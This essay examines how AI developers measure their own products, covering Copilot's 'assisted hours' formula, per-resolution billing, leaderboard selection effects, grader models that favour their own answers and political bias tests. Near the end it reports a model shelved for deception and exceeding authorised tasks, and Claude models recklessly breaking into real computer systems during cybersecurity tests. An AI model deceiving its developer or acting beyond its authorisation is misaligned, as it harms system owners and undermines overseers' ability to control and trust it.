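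The formula also gives Copilot more credit when it takes several attempts to be useful. A user who has to ask four times to get a good answer adds 24 minutes to the total, compared with six for a user who gets one on the first try. Wrong answers count as much as right ones, and no action can subtract time. The published formula counts six minutes of assistance for "How do you feel today, Copilot?", which Microsoft gives as an example of a Copilot Chat prompt.

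"Assisted" is a more careful word than "saved", and Copilot arguably does assist with an hour-long meeting when it summarises it. But multiplying the hours by a wage only makes sense if the employee no longer has to work them. Experienced readers take them that way. In *M365 Copilot Business Outcome Reports (Part 2)*, Sanfilippo (2025), an analyst who spent 14 years at Microsoft, describes the resulting value as the dollar value of the time saved. Even a real saving of time benefits the company financially only if it spends less on labour or gets something valuable done in that time.

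### Where the six minutes come from

The six minutes come from two experiments on freelancers whom Microsoft recruited through Upwork, an online marketplace. Three Microsoft researchers, Edelman, Ngwe and Peng, reported both in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Information Worker Productivity* (2023). They assigned some participants to work with Copilot and others without it, and timed them all.

In the search experiment, 163 people imagined they were joining the procurement department of a fictional company. They had to look up its procurement policy in company files, find in email what help their manager needed, and check a calendar for the times of two meetings. Microsoft reported that people with Copilot took 17 minutes and 54 seconds, compared with 24 minutes and 18 seconds for people without it.

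The difference of 6 minutes and 24 seconds is for the whole exercise, but the dashboard credits six minutes to every prompt. Since the answers were in three places, three prompts per person seems a cautious guess. Each prompt would then save about two minutes, and the 100 prompts in the example would save about 3.6 hours instead of 10.

The six-minute figure for creation has a better basis. In the other experiment, 147 people did three tasks, including drafting a blog post to announce a product. The draft took 8 minutes and 12 seconds with Copilot and 13 minutes and 48 seconds without it, a saving of 5 minutes and 36 seconds. One draft is roughly one creation action, but Microsoft applies the same figure to an entire presentation and to a reworded sentence. Its article says that six minutes probably undercounts the time saved on creation, which is plausible for presentations but not for sentences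 that someone could retype in 30 seconds.

A single factor can still give the right total if the errors cancel out. Suppose a company's log contains 90 rewrites that save one minute each and ten presentations that save 51 minutes each. The average saving is six minutes, so a factor of six minutes per action gives the correct total. At a second company, where staff only rewrite sentences, the same factor would give six times the true saving. Microsoft would need to know how much time each kind of action saves, and how often each customer performs it, to tell which customers get an accurate total.

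The experiments also mainly tested tasks that the researchers expected AI to suit, according to Cambon, Hecht and colleagues (2023), who summarised these and other Microsoft studies in *Early LLM-based Tools for Enterprise Information Workers Likely Provide Meaningful Boosts*. They say that the overall gain in speed is probably much lower, and that readers should bear in mind their conflict of interest as Microsoft researchers studying Microsoft products. The dashboard then applies the results to everything people do with Copilot, including tasks it is poorly suited to.

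In one study from the same report, researchers gave people a search question designed to make an AI tool answer incorrectly, and fewer than half of the people using the tool got it right. The dashboard would count a search like that for six minutes, whether or not the answer was correct.

Some features of the experiments count in Microsoft's favour. In the study of 147 people, Copilot users guessed that it had saved them 36 minutes across the three tasks, but the measured saving was 12. If Microsoft had based its factors on users' guesses, the dashboard might show about three times as many hours. The measured times also included any checking the participants did, so the six minutes account for checking as well as typing. The experiments used the 2023 version of Copilot, so the factors may be too low for some of what it can do now.

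The experiments could not include the consequences of mistakes that surface later. A freelancer who misread the procurement policy faced none, while a real employee might have to cancel an order. The formula deducts nothing for such corrections, or for the extra checking people may do when the work is real.

### Counting meetings at full length

Meetings can easily be the largest part of the total, and the factor used for them has the weakest support. Microsoft's documentation lists that factor's source as "N/A".

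The closest evidence is an experiment in which Microsoft employees wrote an email summarising a 35-minute meeting they had missed. Those with Copilot took about 11 minutes, and those without it took about 43. The saving of 31 minutes is nearly the length of the meeting, so counting the full length as time saved is reasonable for someone who would otherwise have watched the recording and written it up. The comparison was less rigorous than the other two, since whether employees had Copilot depended largely on their division. Cambon and colleagues also report that the emails written with Copilot were slightly less complete, with about 11.1 of 15 important details compared with 12.4 in those written without it.

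But the formula gives the same credit for everyone who opens the recap, including people who attended the meeting and people who would never have watched the recording. It also seems to count each person separately, so if eight people opened the recap of a one-hour meeting, the company would gain eight assisted hours.

Microsoft has much better evidence on whether Copilot reduces the time people spend in meetings. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) reported a trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom were randomly given a Copilot licence. Copilot had no significant effect on time in meetings, although people used it more in Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, than in Outlook or Word. Workers with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, and those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks spent an estimated 3.6 fewer.

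In an earlier analysis of the trial, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found that workers without a licence spent about 4.1 hours a week in Teams meetings. Those with a licence spent about two minutes more, a difference that could easily have been chance. If a worker with that many hours of meetings recapped all of them, the dashboard would show nearly 17 assisted hours in 28 days, valued at almost $1,200.

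Recaps may still be useful without reducing time in meetings, since they could spare people from taking notes or make the meetings more productive. Most participants also had few close colleagues with Copilot, and a team might cut its meetings only once everyone has it. But these possibilities don't justify valuing a recap at the full length of the meeting.

The two analyses also show how much estimates of time saved depend on definitions, even when the data are logs. The earlier one found that a licence saved 12 minutes a week, and the later one found 1.3 hours. The earlier figure covers time spent reading individual emails, while the later one covers whole email sessions, which can include gaps of up to 15 minutes between messages. This change of definition probably accounts for most of the difference, though the later analysis also included more firms.

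A trial like this could replace the fixed factors for email. Saving 1.3 hours a week comes to 5.2 hours per licence over four weeks, an average that includes people who rarely use Copilot. The trial would need repeating as the product changes, and it would leave out benefits other than time. Microsoft's research is more careful than the dashboard it supplies to customers. Although the company ran the trial and its marketing team recruited the firms, its researchers published the disappointing result on meetings along with the good one on email.

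### Defaults and changes to past figures

Microsoft turns on the conversion to dollars by default, and an administrator can disable it for the whole company. At many companies with at least 2,500 users, senior leaders also get access to the dashboard automatically. An executive may see a dollar value for Copilot before anyone has considered whether the formula suits the company.

The hourly rate of $72 comes from US Bureau of Labor Statistics data. Customers can change it, but Microsoft's documentation says that "for the time being" the dashboard will not save the change, so they have to re-enter their rate each time they open it. At a company whose staff cost $30 an hour, the 22 hours in the example are worth $660, but a manager who forgets to change the rate will see $1,584. Saving the setting would presumably be easy, and the default would then matter much less. The documentation describes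 no way to change the six minutes.

Past figures can also change. When employees lose their Copilot licence, Microsoft removes them from every period on the dashboard, including the months when they had one, unless they also have a licence for Viva Insights, its workplace analytics product. Suppose a company buys 100 Copilot licences, and 60 employees use Copilot while 40 never do. The dashboard shows that 60% of licensed employees are active. If the company then takes back the 40 idle licences, the dashboard will show 100% for the earlier months as well, although the company paid for all 100 licences. If active users lose their licences, the total hours for earlier months fall because those users' hours are removed.

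New definitions can raise the numbers too. Microsoft told customers in a notice, *Copilot Dashboard* (2025), that it would begin counting meetings whose automatic recap a user had opened. This would increase assisted hours and their dollar value, "including for prior months". Microsoft first planned the change for June 2025 and, according to a later version of the notice, completed it that December. Recalculating the earlier months was the right choice, because otherwise the graph would have shown a jump unrelated to employees' behaviour. But a manager who compares the new figure with one copied from an old presentation will see an increase that comes only from the new definition.

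Another change may have a similar effect. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would merge its counts of work and web prompts in Copilot Chat. The published formula counts only work prompts. If Microsoft applies the six minutes to the merged count, assisted hours will rise even if Copilot use does not increase.

In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) listed plans to extend estimated assisted hours beyond Copilot's own features to AI agents, with general release due in October. Agents can carry out long tasks with little supervision, which makes it even harder to tell how long a person would have needed, or whether anyone would have done the work at all. A factor from a 2023 experiment with blog posts would be a poor guide to the time agents save.

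### How far Microsoft's caveats help

Microsoft is open about much of this. It calls the factors "broad approximations" and says it will revise them as research improves. It publishes the formula and the list of actions, which people outside the company need in order to criticise the measure in detail. It also offered customers a way to estimate the missing figures by hand for one of the two faults that had made assisted hours too low.

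The formula also does not count the use of Copilot in the note-taking program OneNote, for translating slides or for running Python in Excel. Assisted hours could therefore be an underestimate for a company that relies on these features and holds few meetings. Customers who turn off optional diagnostic data will also see lower figures.

The caveats are less helpful for deciding whether Copilot has failed. The dashboard also tracks ordinary work, such as meeting hours and emails sent. In a guide for customers, Microsoft (2024) sensibly warns that Copilot is "very likely not solely responsible" for changes in these measures. But for each measure, Microsoft also suggests how Copilot might have helped, whether the number went up or down. More meeting hours may mean that meetings have become more valuable, and fewer may mean that they have become more efficient. Either explanation could be true,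 but a customer who accepts both has no result left that would count against Copilot. As with the satisfaction rate, the remedy is to decide in advance which results would count against it.

In its article on assisted hours, Microsoft also encourages leaders to treat the measure as a target, promising that by "working to increase your number" they will see benefits in productivity, innovation and eventually profit. The easiest way to increase the number is to have people send more prompts, so a manager could meet a target by telling staff to ask Copilot for everything, including things they could find faster themselves.

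Customers can learn more from the same logs by applying a range of factors to the raw counts, which the dashboard also shows. For the invented employee, the log supports an estimate of between 3 and 22 hours. To narrow the range, a company could time a random sample of common tasks with and without Copilot, or select actions at random and ask people shortly afterward whether they used the output.

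### When a customer's silence counts as success

Some developers use logs to bill customers as well as to report benefits. Several sell customer service AI agents by the "resolution", so the client company pays for each conversation that the agent is supposed to have settled. In 2025, Intercom charged 99 cents per resolution for its agent, Fin. It counted a resolution if the person confirmed that the answer had helped, or left after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Zendesk, a competitor, used an AI model to judge whether its agent had resolved inactive conversations.

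Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations. In 200 of them the person asks for a human, in 300 the person confirms that the problem is solved, and in 500 the person leaves without doing either. If silence counts as success, the agent's resolution rate is 80%. If 200 of the 500 silent people gave up, the true rate is 60%. At 99 cents per counted resolution, the company using the agent pays $792 for 600 real resolutions, or $1.32 each.

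The conflict of interest is more direct here than with assisted hours, because the developer's count determines the bill. Counting only confirmed successes would also be inaccurate, because satisfied people often say nothing. In the example, it would give 30%, half the true share. Charging by resolution does have an advantage over charging by message or by licence, because the company does not pay for conversations in which the person asks for a human.

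Having an AI model review the silent conversations should catch some failures, such as an answer to the wrong question. It cannot detect a refund that never arrived, or a person who closed the chat and phoned instead. The company that buys the agent can more easily find these cases because it has records of later calls, emails and cancellations. It could also contact a random 100 of the 500 people in the silent conversations. If 60 of them say their problem was solved, the estimate for all 1,000 conversations is 60%, plus or minus about 5 percentage points, provided nearly everyone replies.

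## Developer-run model evaluations: choosing tests, graders and results

Usage dashboards are based on what customers did, but a developer evaluating a model before release can choose everything that goes into the score, from the questions to the number of attempts the model gets. If it can see the results while making these choices, it can raise the score by several points without misreporting anything.

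### From test questions to a score

Suppose a developer compares its new model, A, with a competitor's model, B. A solves 80% of coding tasks and 60% of maths problems, while B solves 70% and 75%. On a test with 75 coding tasks and 25 maths problems, A scores 75% and B scores 71%. With 50 of each, A scores 70% and B scores 72.5%. Either mix is defensible, so the developer can pick the one that favours its own model.

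The developer also writes the instructions for each task and decides how long the models can work and which tools they can use. It has spent months learning which instructions suit its own model and has probably spent much less time on a competitor's. Public leaderboards sometimes let developers choose instructions too. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which sets out the rules of a website where visitors compare AI models, lets developers choose the standing instructions for their own public models.

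The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose model A succeeds 30% of the time on one attempt, which gives it an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. A chart might show A's 83% from five attempts next to model B's 50% from one attempt. Both figures are correct, but B is better for anyone who needs the first answer to be right. Counting any success in five makes more sense for programming, where software can often check the answers and discard the failures.

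Scoring rules can contain accidental mistakes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes one in its "steerability" score for AI agents. Until September 2026, the score measured only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Agents that made many mistakes had many chances to earn credit, and agents that got things right the first time earned none. Arena ranks other companies' models, so the error did not require a conflict of interest. But a developer would probably find such a flaw sooner if it lowered its own agent's score.

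### Why the best of many scores is too high

By the end of training, a developer often has several versions of a new model and has to pick one to release. If it tests them all and publishes only the best score, that score will tend to be too high, because it probably reflects luck as well as ability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and that each score contains an independent random error, whose typical size is the standard error. Each score has a 2.5% chance of being more than 1.96 standard errors too high. The chance that none of the 27 scores is that far above the truth is 0.975^27, or about 50%. So about half the time, the best score is at least about two standard errors too high, and on average it is also about two standard errors too high.

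| Equally good versions tested | Average excess in the best score (standard errors) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

On a test with 500 questions, the score of a model that gets about 80% right has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Publishing only the best score from 27 equally good versions would raise the reported score by about 3.6 points on average.

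This arithmetic assumes that the errors are independent, but versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) studied five closely related versions of a Qwen model. The correlation between their scores was 0.46 in simulations that drew different questions, and 0.92 in simulations that drew different subjects for one of the two tests. With 27 versions, those correlations would give average excesses of about 1.5 and 0.6 standard errors. Two standard errors is therefore closer to a ceiling when all the versions take the same test.

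*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulation in which choosing the best of three versions of a system and reporting its score on the same questions raised the score by 1.5 points. Choosing the best of 50 raised it by 4. A developer with more money for testing could therefore outscore an equally good rival just by trying more versions.

Leaderboards produce a winner's curse even if every developer submits only one model, because first place tends to go to a model that got lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, when it listed 173 models. Two models shared first place with 79.2%, and the researchers estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 percentage points of that score. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.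 Several announced records may therefore have reflected luck more than progress.

Differences between neighbouring models on a leaderboard are often too small to interpret. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on another leaderboard and found that 391 of the score gaps lacked statistical support, even before allowing for hidden testing.

A developer can remove this bias by choosing the best version on one set of questions and reporting its score on another, but the reported score is then less precise. Splitting 500 questions in half raises the standard error of the published score by about 40%. Many developers would presumably rather publish the higher and apparently more precise score from the full set.

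### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. It converts the votes into scores, much like chess ratings. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their comparisons, and one that leads by 11 points should win just under 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers had privately tested many versions on the site and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The researchers saw no private tests by academic groups in that period. Each version faces its own visitors and questions, so the random errors should be nearly independent, and the simple arithmetic therefore applies better here than on a fixed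 test.

The researchers could not see the private scores, so they tested the leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 22 points too high.

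LMArena, the site's operator, disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly said that the two copies' scores were within the expected random error of each other. But private testing lets a developer benefit from that error by submitting the same model twice and keeping the higher score.

LMArena had a better case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had run a simulation in which the published score rose with the number of versions tested. They reported a rise of about 100 points from ten versions in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions elsewhere in the paper. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. The 22-point estimate comes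 from scores with wide margins of error, presumably based on fewer votes, so it is roughly compatible with LMArena's. An advantage of 11 to 22 points could move a model up several places but could not make a weak model look like a leading one.

LMArena also argued that private testing helps developers find and release their best models. This is a reasonable defence when the versions really differ, since users then get a better model. In another of the researchers' experiments, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and some of that gap could be a real difference in quality. But the model that wins the most votes may not be the one the public gets. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the Llama 4 model Meta had entered was customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. The site then added the publicly available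 version.

Both sides had a stake in the argument. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. LMArena was defending its own product. Singh and colleagues said the site had an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025.

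Frequent testing may also give developers useful training data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions graded by an AI model, so the gain might not carry over to human votes.

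Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, a developer that wants a model listed before public release must confirm in writing that it will release that same model. If Arena tested a model privately, it labels the score preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after the release. New votes are a good remedy because they were not used to choose the winner. But the policy does not specify whether the older votes still count. If they do, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an excess of 11 points only to 6.6.

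Arena still lets developers test several versions and shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time, but the April 2026 policy includes neither rule. Publishing every score would let readers correct for the selection, though developers might then test fewer unfinished models on the site.

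### Graders that prefer their own answers

Reading thousands of long answers takes people a lot of time, so developers often use a grader model, an AI model that scores answers from another model or from itself. Recent studies have found that many grader models favour their own answers.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing who had written them. A model that ranks its own answers first might simply have written the best ones, so the researchers compared different graders' rankings of the same answer:

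self-preference = average rank from the other seven models − rank from the model that wrote it

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The researchers' figures imply these average ranks for four of the models, where 1 is best:

| Model | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank the other seven gave them | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
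| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.3 |

An evaluation graded only by GPT-5.6 Sol would have ranked GPT-5.6 Sol near the top, while the other models ranked it in the middle. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, which looks more biased, but the other models also rated those answers highly.

The graders favoured their own answers even when the models' names were hidden, and revealing the names made the preference slightly weaker. They were probably responding to style, formatting or ways of reasoning that resembled their own. Using a related model as the grader does not solve this, since models from the same developer favoured their family's answers by about as much. The graders also ranked an answer about 1.3 places higher if it was twice as long.

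Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so nobody can yet tell which grader came closest to their judgment. One of the eight graders might be correct in ranking its own answers higher than the others do, but they cannot all be correct, because moving one answer up the ranking moves another down.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a smaller but consistent preference for answers from the grader's own model family in four older families of freely downloadable models. No model graded its own answers. The Qwen grader gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support in head-to-head comparisons, while the other three graders gave them 54.4%. Across the four families, the extra support ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Judgements by two human annotators did not account for the preference. Much of it was associated with how predictable the text was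 to the grader, which suggests that graders favour familiar writing.

The same study found that swapping the order of two answers made the graders pick a different winner 55.4% of the time. Developers can deal with this by running every comparison in both orders and counting contradictory results as a tie.

Not every model grader favors work from its own model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama graders rated their own family's work more favorably than other graders did, by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points respectively, but a Qwen grader rated its own family's work 2.8 points less favorably. A developer therefore has to measure its own grader's bias rather than apply a standard correction.

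Using a competitor's model as the grader would only replace one bias with another, since that model may favour its own developer's answers. A panel with equal numbers of graders from several developers is better, although they could still all favour long answers. Checking a sample of grades against human experts' judgments helps with both problems. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* reports that graders built around experts' written standards agreed with experts on the quality of news sources much more closely than ordinary leading models did. Its authors work mainly at Forum AI, which develops such graders, so they have an interest in this result too.

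### Tests of political bias

In late 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a test of political bias in AI models. Political bias is hard to measure because people disagree about what counts as a fair answer, so whoever designs the test has to choose a definition. Both companies had reasons to want good results. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic's announcement came as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

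Anthropic's test measures whether a model treats opposing political views equally well. A model that writes a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other gets a poor score. Anthropic chose the prompts and wrote the grading instructions, and its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main grader. Anthropic was also training Claude to meet its definition of even-handedness, so Claude had an advantage over models whose developers defined fairness differently.

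Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) lists the scores as 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Any preference Claude Sonnet 4.5 had for its own style was not enough to put Claude first, but it may have widened Claude's lead over GPT-5.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Claude was stricter about this, so part of Llama 4's low score probably depends on the choice of grader. The sample was also too small to rank the top models reliably. For a model that scores 95%, the margin of error with 250 prompts is nearly 3 points, which is more than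 the gap between Claude and Gemini.

Anthropic released the prompts and the method so that other developers could reproduce and improve on its findings. An outsider can replace the grader, change the definition of even-handedness or add new topics, and see whether the ranking changes. This answers much of the objection that Anthropic designed the test itself. But publication also lets developers train their models on the prompts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes keeping its test questions secret for this reason, which protects the test but makes it harder for others to check.

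Anthropic has kept using the test before launching new models, and later reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With scores this high, the test can still reveal a sudden decline but has little room to show improvement.

OpenAI built its test around realistic conversations with ChatGPT, arguing that existing tests covered only a narrow part of everyday use. It included only text answers and left out web search because, it said, search uses separate systems to find and choose sources. Leaving out search made the results easier to interpret, but it also means that a good score does not cover a user who asks ChatGPT about an election and gets an answer based on one-sided sources. OpenAI described the evaluation as a way to train its models as well as test them. Training on the evaluation could make ChatGPT fairer, but it weakens the score as evidence, just as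 training on thumbs-up ratings weakens those ratings as evidence.

### Staff surveys as evidence about safety

Some safety decisions depend on whether a model can do much of the work of AI researchers, since such a model could greatly speed up the development of more powerful ones. Standard tests cover only part of a researcher's job, so developers also survey their own staff. METR notes that Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for each of its reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and polled 130 people on Slack for its report on Claude Mythos.

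When a company has to decide whether a model needs stricter safeguards, the conflict of interest favors low estimates, which avoid delay and expense, rather than the high estimates it favors in surveys of time savings. The respondents work for that company and may want the model released, although some will have joined because they worry about the risks.

Small samples make such surveys hard to rely on. Suppose that none of 19 randomly chosen employees thinks a model could replace a junior researcher. At 95% confidence, up to 15% of all employees could still think so, compared with about 2% if none of 130 did. These limits assume a random sample, which a Slack poll is unlikely to be. If people can see one another's votes, a few early answers from senior colleagues could also influence the rest. An average can also hide the answers that matter most for safety, because a team that has discovered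 how to hand over most of its work to the model counts no more than colleagues who have never tried.

Self-reports can err towards caution rather than towards calling a model safe. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys overestimated their gains by counting tasks they would never have done without AI. That error would make a model look closer to automating research than it was. Asking whether the model could replace a colleague may produce a different error, since people could be reluctant to say that their own job is replaceable.

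Employees are still a valuable source because they have used the model for real research before anyone outside the company could. A company could make their answers more useful by choosing respondents at random, keeping votes hidden, and deciding in advance which results would lead to stricter safeguards. It could also have an outside body run the survey, much as METR did when it later assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

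### Subjects that developers leave out

Selective reporting can also leave out a whole subject. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders, in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025). They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They scored the detail on each subject from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly).

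Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside studies averaged 2.64. The gap is large, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. A developer's report gets a zero for every subject it skips, while the researchers found outside studies by searching for those same subjects. They also limited that search to peer-reviewed papers, which excludes much of the weaker work. The scores measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation was.

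Comparing developers with their own past reports is more informative. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early Llama models, but only vaguely for its latest release in the study. Developers' reporting on environmental impact declined markedly after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had provided such information before, so a lack of suitable methods cannot fully explain why they later provided less.

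The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, from a for-profit developer, said of bias that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". Another said companies reported nothing about the environment because they did not want to look bad. A third explanation was that evaluations often happen only if they help to sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, received more attention, partly because it can embarrass a company's customers. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but the motives fit the pattern in the reports.

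Practical obstacles also matter. Interviewees described a shortage of staff and of good methods for several subjects, and smaller developers may have no one to do the work. Some of the researchers disclosed that they had contributed to models or evaluations in the study.

Outsiders can fill some of these gaps, for example by asking a model questions to test it for bias. But they cannot find out how much electricity its training used, or what the people who labelled its data earned, unless the developer tells them. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned the work of labelling and moderation, and outside sources had little on it either. Replacing developers with independent evaluators would not help with facts like these unless someone also required the developers to disclose them.

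### When a developer's own tests count against it

Developers sometimes publish or act on results that hurt them. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The reported problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promises after the GPT-4o episode, and it meant giving up a launch in a very competitive market.

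Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during four cybersecurity tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. The company's mistake had made the break-ins possible, so the disclosure reflected badly on its testing as well as its models. Anthropic also concluded that the models had not tried to conceal what they did. That conclusion is more favourable to the company and depends largely on records that Anthropic holds.

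These cases are strong evidence that in-house teams can find serious faults and that companies sometimes act on them even when doing so hurts the company. Outsiders cannot tell from these cases how often companies do this, because they hear about a shelved model or a disclosed incident but not about a bad result that stayed inside the company. Developers may also have other reasons to disclose, for instance if the owner of a hacked system could make the incident public first.

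A developer could make its record easier to judge by publishing, before testing begins, which tests it plans to run and which scores would stop a release. Readers could then see which results were missing. The plan would need some flexibility, since testers often find the most serious problems by following up on something unexpected.

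## What research on auditors and funders in other industries shows

A developer that has an outsider measure its systems may still choose the outsider, pay for the work or supply the data. Companies in older industries have long had the same kinds of influence over the people who check them, and researchers have estimated how much this changes the results. The best evidence comes from factories in western India.

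### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. Originally, the factory chose and paid the firm. As safeguards, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

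Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform with the regulator's help. They randomly divided 473 factories between the old system and a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool of money paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
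3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later. The researchers call these repeat visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also backchecked some factories under the old system, whose auditors had no reason to expect it. The limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded it, but the backchecks found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported that 73% of factories were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level, compared with 19% in the backchecks. They overstated pollution at some very clean factories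 too, perhaps because making up a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

Across all pollutants, the results imply these shares of readings within the limit:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reform therefore removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new system, which changed who hired the auditors and added checks on their work. So the difference did not arise just because better firms joined the new system.

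About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four researchers' own research network, describes a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants" without separating the two. The size of the average effect depends on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

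The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution and many stayed over the limit. Accurate reports put those factories at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. Better measurement seems to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

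### Which parts of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. They had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor with higher pay and no backchecks could keep the extra money without changing anything. If factories could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still attract business, even with some backchecks.

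The bonus for accuracy came a year later, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at factories under the new system had been falling, but it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, though something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that backchecks improved accuracy, because when the researchers backchecked one of an auditor's factories under the old system, that auditor's later reports on factories under that system became more accurate.

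Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth about $7,300, but they call these estimates far from definitive. They followed the auditors for only two years, and they warn that the people doing backchecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

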